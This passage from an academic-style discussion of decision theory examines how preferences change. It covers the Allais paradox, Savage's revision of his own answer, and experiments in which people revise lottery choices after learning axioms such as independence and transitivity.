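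Adding commitments together raises a further problem. Suppose a person will change her ranking only if an experience breaks two commitments of 4 each. An experience of intensity 7 falls short of their sum, 8, so her ranking stays the same. If every number is squared, the intensity becomes 49 and the commitments add up to 32, so her ranking changes. Both sets of numbers agree about which experiences can break which single commitments, so psychologists cannot tell from evidence about single commitments which set is right. They would also need to find out whether an experience that can overturn either of two preferences alone can overturn both at once.

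The sum also depends on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose he counts eating inside the Bangladeshi restaurant and eating on its terrace as separate options, and the diner has a commitment of 2 to preferring the Afghan restaurant to each. Moving the Afghan restaurant to the bottom now breaks commitments of 2, 2 and 4, which total 8, so a meal of intensity 7 no longer changes her ranking. The analyst could divide the original commitment between the two options, but then the strength of a person's commitments would depend on how finely he described her options.

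Strohmaier and Messerli mention a simpler version with only a few levels, in which a medium experience can overturn a low commitment but not a high one. This avoids addition, but we still have to say that an experience and a commitment are at the same level. To say that Doyle and Paris had equally intense experiences, we also have to compare intensities between people.

Even with a suitable scale, the model would have trouble with slow changes. The former smoker came to dislike cigarettes over months, perhaps without any intense experience. To explain this, we would have to let small experiences accumulate or say that her commitment to liking cigarettes gradually weakened. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what determines commitments.

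They also intend the model to show how a rational person should change. They argue that abandoning a degree because of a paper cut would be foolish, since nobody who did such things could complete a long plan. But the intensity of an experience is a poor guide to whether the change it causes is reasonable. A terrifying accident on the way to a lecture gives the student no good grounds for leaving medicine, though an afternoon of quiet reflection may.

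### What has to stay fixed

Each model works out the consequences of a change by keeping something else constant:

| Model | Input | Output | Fixed during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised conditioning | New probabilities or desirabilities for a partition | New probabilities and desirabilities for all propositions | Conditional desirabilities, given each member of the partition |
| Preference revision | A preference gained or lost | The nearest consistent ranking | As many other preferences as possible, and the priority among them |
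| Reason-based model | A change in which properties are salient | A new ranking of options | The weighing of sets of properties |
| Commitment model | An experience with a certain intensity | The old ranking, or the one that breaks the fewest commitments by weight | The person's commitments |

If nothing stayed fixed, a change in one preference would have no definite consequences for the others, so the analyst would have to list every new preference separately. The fixed part can also provide the scale needed to measure a change of taste. For example, we can compare the 6 units by which patient work became more attractive to the student with the 5 units by which she prefers a medical degree if she is going to work with patients.

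But the same thing need not stay fixed the next time. Suppose that a year later the student comes to think a physics degree is just as good as a medical one for someone who works with patients. The 5-unit difference, which didn't change during her summer on the ward, is now gone. Bradley's rule allows this if we use the four combinations of course and job as the new partition. Something else then has to stay constant, such as how much she would want to live near her family in each of the four cases. That could change later too, so the rule doesn't require any particular preference to last a lifetime.

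Preference revision is similar, although repeating it can be difficult. In Haret and Wallner's version, the old ranking must be complete, but the new one may be incomplete if the person gives up two comparisons of equal priority. They say it is then unclear whether she can apply the procedure again. If no two of her comparisons have equal priority, her new ranking is complete and she avoids this problem. She still has to order her new comparisons by priority, but this order can differ from the old one.

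Commitments could also change between experiences. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that an argument against lying might make someone more committed to honesty without making her want it more. Only the reason-based model keeps the same thing fixed through every change it describes, so it cannot represent the student who comes to love mathematics.

A theory that lets everything vary between changes can describe any life in retrospect, but it cannot predict a series of changes unless it also specifies how the partitions, priorities or commitments will develop. That requires some regularity that holds throughout the series. The regularity might be a fact about how people get used to things or how attachments weaken, and need not be anything the person wants. So even a successful theory of how basic preferences change need not assign her a single utility function for life.

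## Experiments that teach people the rules of rational choice

Many people choose inconsistently between gambles, even when the choices are minutes apart, whereas models of changing preferences usually start with someone whose preferences are consistent at any one time. Since the 1960s, researchers have shown people the axioms that their choices violate and then let them choose again. Someone who changes her mind after such a lesson has learned a rule for deciding, without learning anything new about the gambles or about how much she likes money.

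### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that no utility function can fit. In a common version, the first choice is between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and the second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of nothing
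- D: a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing

A common pair of answers is A and D. To see what these answers require, set u(0) = 0 and u(5 million) = 1, which we may do because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, and let u(1 million) = x. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B only if

x > 0.10 × 1 + 0.89x, so 0.11x > 0.10, so x > 10/11

She prefers D to C only if

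0.10 × 1 > 0.11x, so x < 10/11

A utility function can fit either answer, but no utility function can fit both.

The two answers conflict with independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. B is the same as an 11% chance of playing G and an 89% chance of $1 million. If we replace G with $1 million for certain, we get A. If we then change the 89% chance of $1 million to an 89% chance of nothing in both options, A becomes C and B becomes D. So a person who prefers the certain million to G should choose A and C, and a person who prefers G should choose B and D.

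### How Savage revised his answer

Leonard Savage, whose own theory contains a version of this axiom, considered the problem with prizes half as large and at first preferred A and D. He then pictured each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the larger prizes, in millions of dollars, his table looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
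| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. By Savage's sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same results in some states, the choice between them should depend only on the other states. He therefore reasoned that these tickets should not affect either choice. On the first 11 tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage found that he still preferred the certain prize on those tickets, so he kept A and switched from D to C.

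*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) begins with Savage's comment that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error". Savage granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense.

The axiom did not determine which answer he should give up. Someone else could look at the same table, decide that a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million is worth the risk, and switch from A to B instead. Both revisions restore consistency, but they put the value of $1 million on opposite sides of 10/11.

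A defender of A and D could instead redescribe the outcomes, since leaving with nothing may be worse for someone who has turned down a certain million. If that outcome has a utility of −1, A is better than B whenever x is above 9/11, and a person for whom x is 0.85 can consistently choose A and D. Savage's table makes this defence harder because it shows that someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 has also missed a million that she would have won with C. Regret over the missed prize therefore lowers the value of D as much as that of B. The defence works only if she minds giving up certainty more than she minds missing a prize.

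### Arguments on both sides

Savage was not a typical subject, since he was defending his own axiom. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a study of business executives that Kenneth MacCrimmon reported in 1968. The executives first made a series of choices and read arguments for and against five axioms of decision theory. MacCrimmon then discussed the axioms with each of them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most choices satisfied the axioms either at the start or after the discussion. But the discussions were unscripted, and later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives towards the axioms.

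In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices in Allais's problem and in a related one from Daniel Ellsberg, in which people tend to avoid bets whose chances they do not know. The subjects then read arguments for and against their choices, and few changed their answers.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had people read and rate the arguments before choosing. The subjects found the argument against independence more convincing in both problems, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as expected utility theory requires. Benjamin and colleagues call this result puzzling. It suggests that we can't safely infer what people will choose from the arguments they approve of, or the reverse.

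Other studies also gave mixed results. Moskowitz (1974) used real stakes and found that people moved slightly towards expected utility after reading one argument on each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked people to rate 20 decision rules. People usually rated the rules behind common violations above the axioms, but their choices often contradicted their ratings. Eli (2017) trained subjects to understand three rules: independence, a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a rule that conflicts with both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have.

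Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 subjects and real incentives. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study confirmed a striking finding from 1974, that people violated the sure-thing principle systematically only after reading the arguments. Reading the arguments may therefore have helped to produce the violations. At the least, these people had just read the case for the axiom, so their choices can't be explained by their never having heard it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in a revised version of their paper that people often kept the choices that violated the axiom, both in this study and in a further one that Humphrey and Kruse published in 2025.

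### Paying people to endorse a rule

An argument about one problem cannot show whether a person accepts an axiom as a general rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked people about the rules first, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. Their main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six axioms:

- **Transitivity:** if you choose one lottery over a second, and the second over a third, you choose the first over the third.
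- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the others is no longer available.
- **Dominance:** you choose a lottery over another if, for every amount, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount.
- **Independence:** your preference survives mixing both lotteries with the same third one.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part in both of them does not change your choice.
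- **Consistency:** you choose the same way whenever the same choice comes up.

In the first stage, subjects decided whether to let each rule choose for them. If a subject selected transitivity and the experimenters then picked this decision for payment, she would choose between lotteries A and B, and between B and C. If she chose A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A rather than C. If she had not selected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. She saw the rule as a diagram of coloured circles and knew only that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30, so she had to judge the rule without knowing the particular lotteries.

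People might select a rule only to please the experimenter or to avoid the work of choosing. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a "control axiom" for each real one, with the conclusion reversed. Under reversed transitivity, for instance, a subject who chose the first lottery over the second and the second over the third would receive the third rather than the first. They also included six meaningless rules to make the pairs harder to notice. Subjects selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time.

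In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took these choices from earlier studies because people had often violated the axioms when making them. Endorsing an axiom did not make subjects more likely to obey it. The violation rate was 30% for axioms they had endorsed and 24% for axioms they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made, with an explanation of what following the rule would have led to. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The percentages below are shares of violations, not of people, and some people had many more violations than others.

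| Response | Real axioms (468 violations) | Control axioms (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Anything else | 3% | 11% |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, subjects who resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom changed the choices 79% of the time for real axioms and 36% of the time for control axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood the axiom and what her choices implied. They conclude that many violations are mistakes in this sense, but do not claim that violations are mistakes in general.

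The 37% of conflicts that people left alone are hard to interpret. Some subjects may have wanted to keep the axiom as a rule but make an exception to it, while others may just have been tired. In another version of the experiment, in which people paid $1 for choosing without a rule, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

### Which axioms people correct

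The total of 468 violations combines very different results for different axioms. Dominance accounts for 194 of the violations, and subjects changed their lottery choices in only 29% of those. They changed their choices in 78% of the 63 violations of irrelevant alternatives, 66% of the 41 violations of transitivity and 79% of the 52 violations of consistency. For independence, the axiom behind Allais's problem, subjects changed their choices in 34% of 96 violations, dropped the axiom in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%.

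Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence and its reversed version online, with 500 people. This time subjects changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of 471 violations, and to fit the reversed version in 31% of 216 violations. If people are just as willing to change their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense, their changes to fit independence are weak evidence that they find it compelling.

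The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). We might have expected the opposite if changing one's choices showed that one had understood the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are not easy to interpret. One possibility is that some people rely on a rule when they find a choice difficult.

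Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026). They objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated several decisions by the same person as independent, and had given more weight to axioms with more lottery questions. So for each axiom that a person had endorsed and violated, they calculated a single score, the share of her violations that she corrected by changing her lottery choices. With all the axioms pooled, people still corrected themselves more often towards the real axioms than towards the reversed ones. When Bayle and colleagues analysed each axiom separately, the difference was clear only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

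This does not show that people are content to violate the other four. The data contain only seven violations of the reversed version of consistency, because so few subjects selected it, and only eight violations of the reversed version of branch independence. A comparison with so few cases could easily miss a real difference, especially for consistency, where subjects corrected most violations of the real axiom. The finding about independence is better supported, because the much larger online experiment had a similar result.

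Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people and a preregistered analysis plan, testing only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had endorsed and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, and people who had endorsed and violated its reverse corrected 7%. In the original laboratory data, the averages were 71% and 17%. The effect appeared again but was much smaller, and most violations remained. In the online experiment, 51% of participants endorsed the reversed rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory, which suggests that many of them were not reading carefully.

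Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it, but also that people may fail to recognise their violations of the more complicated axioms, even when an experimenter points them out. These explanations are in tension, since a person who can't see that her choices break a rule has not rejected the rule by keeping those choices. Both in the laboratory and online, subjects more often left the conflict between their choices and the axiom unresolved than dropped independence, so the results do not favour outright rejection.

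### Two framings on one screen

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without asking them to endorse any axiom. The students saw effectively the same choice presented in different ways. One version showed a lottery that led to further lotteries, while another showed only the overall chance of each final amount. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both, but 26.1% of the students who later returned for a second session answered them differently at first.

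The experimenters then put a student's two answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. She could change one answer, both or neither. About half the time, they showed her a pair that was already consistent. This placebo measured how often people change an answer simply because someone asks about it.

Of the 596 students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. These students revised their original answers in 46.0% of cases where the answers were inconsistent and in 1.9% of the placebo cases. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies between framings fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and intransitive patterns fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students had several rounds to reconsider, so some of the gain may have come from repetition alone.

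Benjamin and colleagues broke independence down into six simpler requirements for the students to judge, including the one about combining the stages of a lottery. Violations became less common for five of the six. The sixth requires people to ignore what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. The students were as inconsistent on this one at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that some people care about what might have been. The defence of A and D in Allais's problem appeals to a similar concern.

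Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which a student's attitude to risk can change as she reconsiders her answers, and the answers contain some random error. The variance of the error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while the average attitude to risk did not change systematically. This is what we would expect if the students were correcting errors rather than changing their attitudes to risk. But the model assumes that their underlying preferences fit expected utility theory, so we can't use it to test whether they do.

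### Violations that people stand by

Someone may have a good reason to violate an axiom, and an experiment can make that reason easier or harder to see. Herweg and colleagues give this example, with prizes in euros:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so by dominance everyone should choose the first. But anyone who chooses it risks getting nothing when the second would have paid €30 (the last column). In an earlier experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second lottery in a version with smaller prizes.

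The wish to avoid regret can also lead to choices that run in a circle. Suppose three lotteries pay the following amounts, depending on which of three events occurs:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Lottery Y | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Lottery Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A person may choose Y over X because she would hate to get 5 in the second column when she could have had 14. She may choose Z over Y because she would hate to get 3 in the third column when she could have had 9. And she may choose X over Z because she would hate to get 9 in the first column when she could have had 24. She can explain each choice, but no utility function over amounts of money fits all three.

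Herweg and colleagues used lotteries of this kind in an experiment in Bonn to test dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency, but not independence itself. As in Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, subjects could let an axiom determine their choices, then chose between lotteries and could revise afterwards. But this experiment had no control axioms, and the experimenters called each rule a "choice assistant". Subjects could also reconsider every relevant choice, whether or not it conflicted with a rule they had selected.

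They call a violation a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and changes her choices to obey it. They call it intentional if she ends up not endorsing the axiom and still violates it. The main analysis covers 237 subjects and four axioms, which gives 948 combinations of a person and an axiom:

- In 59% of them, the person never violated the axiom.
- In 16%, her behaviour was hard to interpret.
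- In the remaining 25%, or 240 cases, Herweg and colleagues could clearly class the violation as a mistake or as intentional.

About 70% of those 240 violations were intentional by this definition, or about 18% of all 948 combinations. They could classify fewer than half of the 237 subjects across all four axioms. Of those, 52% violated at least one axiom intentionally, 24% made only mistakes and 24% never violated any.

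The word "intentional" may also be too strong. A subject can meet the definition by declining the axiom at the start, violating it and then leaving her choices unchanged. For her violation to count as a mistake, she has to revise her choices, so tired or indifferent subjects are more likely to be classed as intentional violators. A subject may also decline an axiom without rejecting it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own experiment, a person who expects to follow a rule anyway has no strong reason to let it determine her choices.

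Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result. They found that the person's attitude to the axiom had changed in 29% of the intentional violations, compared with 3% of the mistakes. Everyone in the intentional group finished without endorsing the axiom, so those whose attitude changed had endorsed it and then withdrawn their support. This is good evidence that they meant to keep their choices. In the other 71% of intentional violations, the person had never endorsed the axiom, and the evidence that they meant to keep their choices is weaker.

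### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict only if they had endorsed an axiom and then violated it. Humphrey and Kruse objected in their 2025 paper that this leaves out the people most likely to reject the axiom. Herweg and colleagues could measure the effect in their own data, by recalculating the share of clear violations that were intentional using only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start:

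| Axiom | Intentional, all subjects | Intentional, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

The restriction lowers every figure by about 30 percentage points, so it accounts for much of the disagreement. It also changes the question, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures measure what people do when their choices conflict with a rule they accept. People who never accepted the rule have no such conflict, but we have to count them to know how many violators regard the rule as binding. Even among people who initially endorsed the rule, mistakes clearly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance.

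The way an experiment displays lotteries affects how often people violate the axioms. Herweg and colleagues gave their lotteries to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which is how Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented theirs. Nobody violated dominance with the lists, because subjects could see at once that one lottery gave a better chance of €9, whereas 52% of subjects had violated it at least once when the events were lined up or spelled out. But a list can also hide dominance. Herweg and colleagues think Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects compared their lists line by line and that this probably led them to the worse lottery.

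The display had much less effect on whether people stood by their violations. With the plain lists, the share of violations that were intentional was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, close to the figures for all subjects in the other formats. So the display probably doesn't explain why Herweg and colleagues found so many intentional violations of these three axioms. The display can still affect an overall average by changing which axioms people violate. Excluding dominance violations from Nielsen and Rehbeck's 468 raises the share in which people changed their lottery choices from 47% to about 59%.

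The control axioms may have made the genuine axioms look better. A person who ranked the first lottery above the third, and has just read that she should prefer the third, may find ordinary transitivity especially sensible. Benjamin and colleagues raise a related worry, that presenting an axiom as a simple rule is already an argument for it, while nothing in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment suggested a reason to reject it. Nielsen and Rehbeck can reply that the control axioms came from the same experimenters in the same format, and few people in the laboratory selected them. This is a good answer to the charge that subjects would agree to anything, but it doesn't address the worry that absurd rules made the sensible ones more appealing.

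Without control axioms, the subjects in Bonn endorsed the real axioms less often:

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck (with control axioms) | Herweg and colleagues (without) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% |

These differences fit the suspicion that control axioms make the real ones look better, but they do not establish it, because Herweg and colleagues also worded the rules more precisely and drew their subjects from a different university. Their version of consistency is also more demanding, since it applies to any two lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes, even if the prizes depend on different events. To isolate the effect of the control axioms, researchers would have to give two groups identical descriptions of the real axioms and show the control axioms to only one group.

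## Whether a decision method corrects preferences or changes them

When Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem, he said that he had corrected an error. That description assumes he already had a ranking of the gambles, which his first answer got wrong. Suppose someone else gives the common answers, A ($1 million for certain) and D (a 10% chance of $5 million), then learns the independence axiom, accepts it and changes one answer. We can read her revision in three ways.

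She may have corrected a mistake. If so, she had a complete ranking of gambles all along and misreported it in one of her first answers. Or she may have filled a gap. If so, she had no settled view of how a certain $1 million compares with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, answered each question as best she could, and formed a view once she saw that the two questions were connected. Or she may have acquired a new value. If so, both of her first answers were sincere, but she now wants her choices to be consistent and is willing to give up one of those answers to make them so.

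When someone revises her preferences after a lesson about independence, the analyst can treat her utility function as fixed only if she corrected a mistake. If she filled a gap, her old comparisons can all stay, but the analyst has to add new ones. If she came to care about consistency, something she wants has changed. Adaptive utility also assumes that the agent already has a taste she doesn't yet know, but there she learns about it from how satisfied she is with outcomes. A lesson about independence doesn't let her experience an outcome, such as having a million dollars.

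### Two repairs of the Allais choices

She can satisfy independence by switching either from D to C, as Savage did, or from A to B. If getting nothing has utility 0 and getting $5 million has utility 1, the first switch requires x, the utility of $1 million, to be above 10/11, and the second requires it to be below 10/11.

The two repairs give her different utility functions, both of which obey every axiom. Suppose the first leaves her with x = 0.95 and the second with x = 0.85. If she then has to choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, she should take the million after the first repair and the gamble after the second.

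So if one of her answers was a mistake, she needs evidence beyond the axiom to find out which. Savage got such evidence from his table of numbered tickets. If he already preferred the certain prize on the first 11 tickets before he drew the table, he may well have corrected a mistake. But the table may instead have prompted the preference.

Now suppose her preferences had a gap, so that she would have accepted any value of x between 0.85 and 0.95. The expected utility of A minus that of B is 0.11x − 0.10, and the difference between C and D is the same. Over this range it runs from −0.0065 to 0.0045, so either answer to each question is permissible by itself. Independence links the two questions, so of the four possible pairs of answers, only A with C and B with D remain. She has learned about the link, but neither the lesson nor her earlier preferences settle which pair to choose.

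If she came to value consistency, she will probably give up whichever answer she cares about less. Someone strongly attached to the certain million who only weakly prefers D will end up with A and C. We would expect the same change from someone correcting a mistake, so we can't tell from her keeping the stronger preference whether she corrected a mistake or came to value consistency. An experimenter who counts only how many people become consistent will learn even less, because the count is the same whichever answer they give up.

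### How to tell the three apart

We could get useful evidence by asking her again later, asking the questions in a different order, or giving her a good argument for the answer she dropped.

| | She corrected a mistake | She filled a gap | She came to value consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| She faces similar gambles weeks later | She gives the revised answer even if she has forgotten the lesson | She may need to remember how she filled the gap | She stays consistent as long as she still cares about it |
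| She meets the questions in the other order | She makes the same repair | She may make the other repair | She drops whichever answer matters less to her |
| She hears an argument for the answer she dropped | She keeps the revised answer | She may switch | She may switch, if she can change the other answer too |

After Daniel Kahneman's death, Robert Sugden published emails in which Kahneman had described two cases that give different results on the test of order. In the first, reported in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024), people imagine losing a theatre ticket and losing the same amount in cash, and say in each case whether they would now buy a ticket. Those who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said they would buy, and kept to that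 answer for the lost ticket. Both groups tended to end up willing to buy a ticket.

In the second case, people choose between medical programmes, and their choice depends on whether they read how many lives each would save or how many would be lost. Kahneman said that people who saw that their two answers conflicted were "dumbfounded". Neither answer seemed to them to express their real preference better.

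These observations were informal and reported without figures. The medical case looks like a gap that reflection does not fill. In the ticket case, people may have corrected a mistake, or they may have learned a rule, such as ignoring money they cannot get back, and found it persuasive in either order. To tell which happened, we would have to give them the best opposing argument, perhaps that nobody should pay twice for the same play, and see whether they changed back.

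Memory makes it harder to test a revised preference by checking whether it lasts. Aldrovandi and Heussen (2011) argue in *Preference stability and memory* that people largely reconstruct their preferences in hindsight. They cite an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people went to some lengths to justify a choice they wrongly believed they had made. Someone who repeats her revised answer after a month may be defending what she remembers saying. New gambles with the same structure make a better test than the original ones, because she has no old answer to repeat.

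Unstable answers also don't prove that no ranking exists. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995) found that people's order of preference over a large set of gambles changed with how they had to respond. Preferences between apartments also differed depending on whether people chose between them or rated their attractiveness, and the attribute people judged more important counted for more when they chose. Mellers and colleagues could explain these reversals with constant utilities by assuming that people change their strategy, or the weights they give to attributes, from task to task. But this explanation depends on having the right model of how people respond, and under a different model the same reversals could be due to changes in the utilities.

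### Are preferences waiting to be discovered?

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott defended the idea that people correct mistakes about preferences they already have, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Sugden, Plott held that everyone has coherent preferences but does not always act on them. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task are prone to various biases, but with enough practice and a strong enough incentive, they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

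Kahneman and Tversky had similarly written in 1979 that people normally correct their preferences when they realise that these are inconsistent. They made this claim in the paper that introduced prospect theory, their alternative to expected utility theory as a description of choice. Sugden points out that they offered no evidence for it, and suspects it was a tactical concession to economists.

By 1996 Kahneman had become a critic of the idea. He objected that Plott treated rational behaviour as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain departures from it. Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and they use the same cue when they judge distances correctly. Similarly, whatever leads people to make inconsistent choices may also affect them when their choices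 happen to be consistent.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that it seems to protect expected utility theory from contrary evidence, because the theory's defenders can blame any violation on subjects lacking the opportunity or incentive to discover what they wanted. They worked out what the hypothesis would imply for experimental design and how to control for it. Sugden reports that in the tests he and his colleagues ran, violations often persisted after people had repeatedly made the same kind of decision for real money, sometimes in a market.

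One persistent violation is preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she rejected. Sugden and his co-authors studied it in repeated markets and doubted that such markets generally reveal preferences free of anomalies, even among the traders who determine the price. A defender of Plott could reply that these people needed more practice, but no experiment could refute this unless he says in advance how much practice is enough.

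### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argued that people's choices can seem to come from stable preferences when they do not. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, an effectively random number. She then stated the most she would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

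Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those with numbers in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other. They seemed to know which product they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of a shopper who would accept any value from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, and she says yes. To be consistent, she then has to value the rare wine at more than $25. Had she said no, she could just as consistently have valued both wines at less than $25. An observer who saw only her later choices couldn't tell that they depend on an answer she could easily have given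 the other way.

Students may have tried to guess the market prices of familiar products, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played it to 132 people and asked how much money each would want to hear it again. Those who first considered hearing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise would last longer.

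In another experiment, people heard three different noises and considered a hypothetical payment for each. One group considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the other considered the same amounts in the opposite order. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three amounts. The group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents to hear the third noise again, and the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45, so the first amount mattered more than the latest one. If people had a settled price for hearing annoying noises, the order of the amounts should not have affected what they asked for.

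The effect did not carry over to choices between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vice, where the order of the amounts made no significant difference. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and in 2014 Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much smaller effect for the annoying noise than the original study had. The figures of $56 and $16 are therefore best treated as an extreme case.

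Even so, these experiments are evidence that people's rankings have gaps. The students could compare two wines but could not say precisely how either compared with money. Sometimes people may not even know whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three studies in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had tried a sample of it. Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while being asked about it or while deciding. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) write in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take the middle position that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product. People may likewise construct their preferences about gambles for $5 million, since most people are new to them.

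### What happens when people choose repeatedly

If people can find or form a ranking by thinking, they should become more consistent when they face the same choices again, even if nobody teaches them a rule. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. The subjects chose from 15 sets of two, three or four lotteries, with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. They saw each set five times, making 75 decisions in total, and received no feedback. They could also decline to choose, at a cost of 0.50 if that decision later counted for payment.

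| Share of subjects | First 15 decisions | Last 15 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a single strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Declined to choose at least once | 16% | 15% |

By the last round, 57.5% of the subjects were choosing as if they maximised some utility function. They took 8 seconds per decision, down from 21. Earlier experiments, each with about 50 people, had disagreed about whether thought alone makes people's choices more rational. In 2001, Hey found no evidence that people became more rational, while in 2015 Birnbaum and Schmidt found fewer violations with repetition. In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, people moved towards expected utility theory only if they saw their chosen lotteries played out after each decision.

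Compliance with independence improved less than almost anything else Dohmen and Gerasimou measured. The failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.060). Their test used only one pair of choices. People chose between two lotteries, then between the same two with every chance of winning halved, and independence requires picking the corresponding lottery both times. Someone choosing at random would fail half the time, so a 25% failure rate is less impressive than it would be on a test with many chances to fail. Repetition therefore seems to bring people to a consistent ranking more readily than to the independence axiom, which Allais challenged.

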